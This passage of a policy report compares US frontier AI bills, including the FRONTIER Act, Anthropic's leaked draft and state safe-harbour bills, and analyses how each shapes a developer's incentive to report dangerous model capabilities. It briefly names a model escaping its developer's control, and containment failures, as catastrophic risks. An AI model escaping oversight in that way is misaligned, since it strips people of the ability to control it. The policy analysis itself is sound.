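The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be months away. A court might decide that Congress meant something stricter, but the example developer could not assume it was safe from an order just because its model was on isolated computers, especially if it planned to release the model soon.

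This power gives a developer a strong reason to think carefully before reporting. Immunity from lawsuits or fines would not protect it from an order, as with the June order against Anthropic, and its report could supply the factual basis for one. A very large developer would gain less by staying silent, because its verifier might report the ability anyway. Smaller developers could still realistically stay silent.

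The procedure would be fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026. H.R. 9925 would require an order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the risk. A developer that reported the example finding along with a credible plan for safeguards might persuade Commerce that no order was needed.

But judges could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days, so a provisional order could have imposed the same restriction without a judge reviewing it. The secretary could also limit an order to particular categories of people, such as foreign nationals.

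Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June as a de facto licensing scheme. The bill would set rules for some such restrictions, but it would not necessarily have prevented the June order, because Commerce had relied on export law and could say that it was protecting military secrets or keeping technology from foreign rivals. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the order.

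### Support and criticism

Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it would regulate only a handful of companies.

The bill's limits on state law drew the most serious criticism. The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so much state law. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the limits before introducing H.R. 9925. The limits still cover transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of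 SB 53 and the laws modelled on it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would also use outside evaluators, but it would make a model much harder to block.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Verifiers licensed by Commerce | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
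| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Role of the court | Reviews a final order and overturns it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, Commerce could seek an order only over a foreseeable and imminent risk that met the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

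The example developer would have less to fear from reporting under this draft. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, which would be hard while the model stayed on isolated computers. But the evaluator's duty to report also depends on imminence, so the evaluator might not have to tell Commerce about the finding.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim did credit the draft with good security provisions, and with handling containment failures and automated AI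 research better than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas from the company's June policy framework into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted his statement and answered that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what a company is asking for. Cimino acknowledged that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

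The critics have the better argument about evaluators, partly because Anthropic itself had made a similar one. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) warned that companies might seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. The draft bars developers from making payment depend on the result, but this does not solve the problem, because an evaluator also wants to be hired again.

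The arguments over who should decide are more evenly balanced. After June, Anthropic had good reason to want an independent judge, and a fair hearing takes some time. But a judge hearing the case afresh could take weeks to understand the technical evidence, while a released model could do harm within days. The FRONTIER Act's short suspension followed by a hearing seems better suited to a real emergency. Congress could make it fairer by allowing a court to review the provisional order quickly.

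### The Senate talks and the federal bills in December 2026

In late October, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The negotiators had reportedly considered a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm.

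A duty of care concerns what a developer does with a finding. Releasing the example model without safeguards would probably breach the duty, while keeping it on isolated computers probably would not. The duty could encourage testing if courts treated a failure to test as unreasonable. But it would not protect a developer that reported its findings candidly, and the report could help prove that the developer knew what precautions it needed to take. The duty's effect would depend heavily on who could enforce it, and the senators do not appear to have published a text by early December.

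H.R. 9925 went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and then to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9925 by early December. Like H.R. 9477, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft proposal.

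### Safe harbours in two state bills

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the bill, which does not appear to have become law before the legislative session ended in November 2026.

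A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have required less of developers. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. SB 3444 does not appear to have become law, but Illinois enacted a different bill on frontier AI, SB 315.

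The two bills would have affected the example developer differently. Under SB 813, the developer would have had a reason to show the finding to a certifier, because a certificate obtained by hiding it might not hold up in court. The certifier might then have insisted on safeguards. The government would not necessarily have learned of the ability, unless the certifier also had to report it.

Under SB 3444, the developer could have published its own account without convincing an outsider that the model was safe. Reporting a danger might even have lost it the protection, because the bill made an exception for recklessness. If the developer reported that its model could break into hospital systems and then released it with weak safeguards, the report would help a hospital prove recklessness. Recklessness would be harder to prove against a developer that had never tested for hacking. The exception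 is sensible, but it gives developers another reason not to test for dangerous capabilities.

### The case for and against a developer safe harbour

Supporters argue that a safe harbour gives developers certainty, because a developer knows whether it holds a certificate but can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable care for a new technology. Certification also gives developers a reason to invite scrutiny. A developer would normally prefer to keep the example finding from outsiders, but it might share the finding with a certifier if that could protect it from a very large lawsuit.

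The main objection is that the protection depends on the quality of the certifier. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards for a model cost $30 million and reduce the damages the developer expects to pay from $80 million to $20 million. Certification is free and provides a complete defence, but only a strict certifier requires the safeguards.

| | Developer's cost with safeguards | Developer's cost without safeguards |
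|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $50 million | $80 million |
| Certificate from a strict certifier | $30 million | Not available |
| Certificate from a lax certifier | $30 million | $0 |

Without a safe harbour, the threat of lawsuits is enough to make the developer add safeguards. A safe harbour preserves that result only if the certifier is strict. With a lax certifier, the developer leaves the safeguards out to save $30 million, and its victims bear the $80 million of expected harm.

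Developers would prefer lax certifiers if they could choose. Bullock predicted that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers would have a stronger incentive to choose a lax certifier if a certificate also protected them from lawsuits.

The usual reply is that verifiers would be licensed. The FRONTIER Act would require them to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department would have to approve their methods in advance. Random assignment, as in Anthropic's framework, would go further by preventing developers from choosing their verifiers. These measures would help, but officials might not discover that a verifier was too lenient until after a disaster, and its earlier certificates would presumably still protect developers from claims over harm that had already happened.

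Victims could also go uncompensated even if the certifier did its job. In the invented example, $20 million of expected harm remains after the safeguards, and a complete defence would leave the victims to bear it. Anthropic's June framework argues that compliance with a federal law should not itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

Supporters can answer that a legislature could offer less than a complete defence. It could have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, while allowing the hospital to prove otherwise. It could also require certified developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a public health law that combines immunity with a federal program to compensate people who are seriously injured. The Act has no such program for people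 harmed by a model, although they could still sue the developer.

A presumption is easier to justify than a complete defence because it keeps some pressure on the developer after certification. Guerrero and Innes's findings on environmental audits support the same conclusion. A legislature could also limit the presumption to developers that promptly tell both the certifier and the government about any dangerous capability they discover. The example developer would then benefit from reporting early, and would lose the presumption if it hid the finding.
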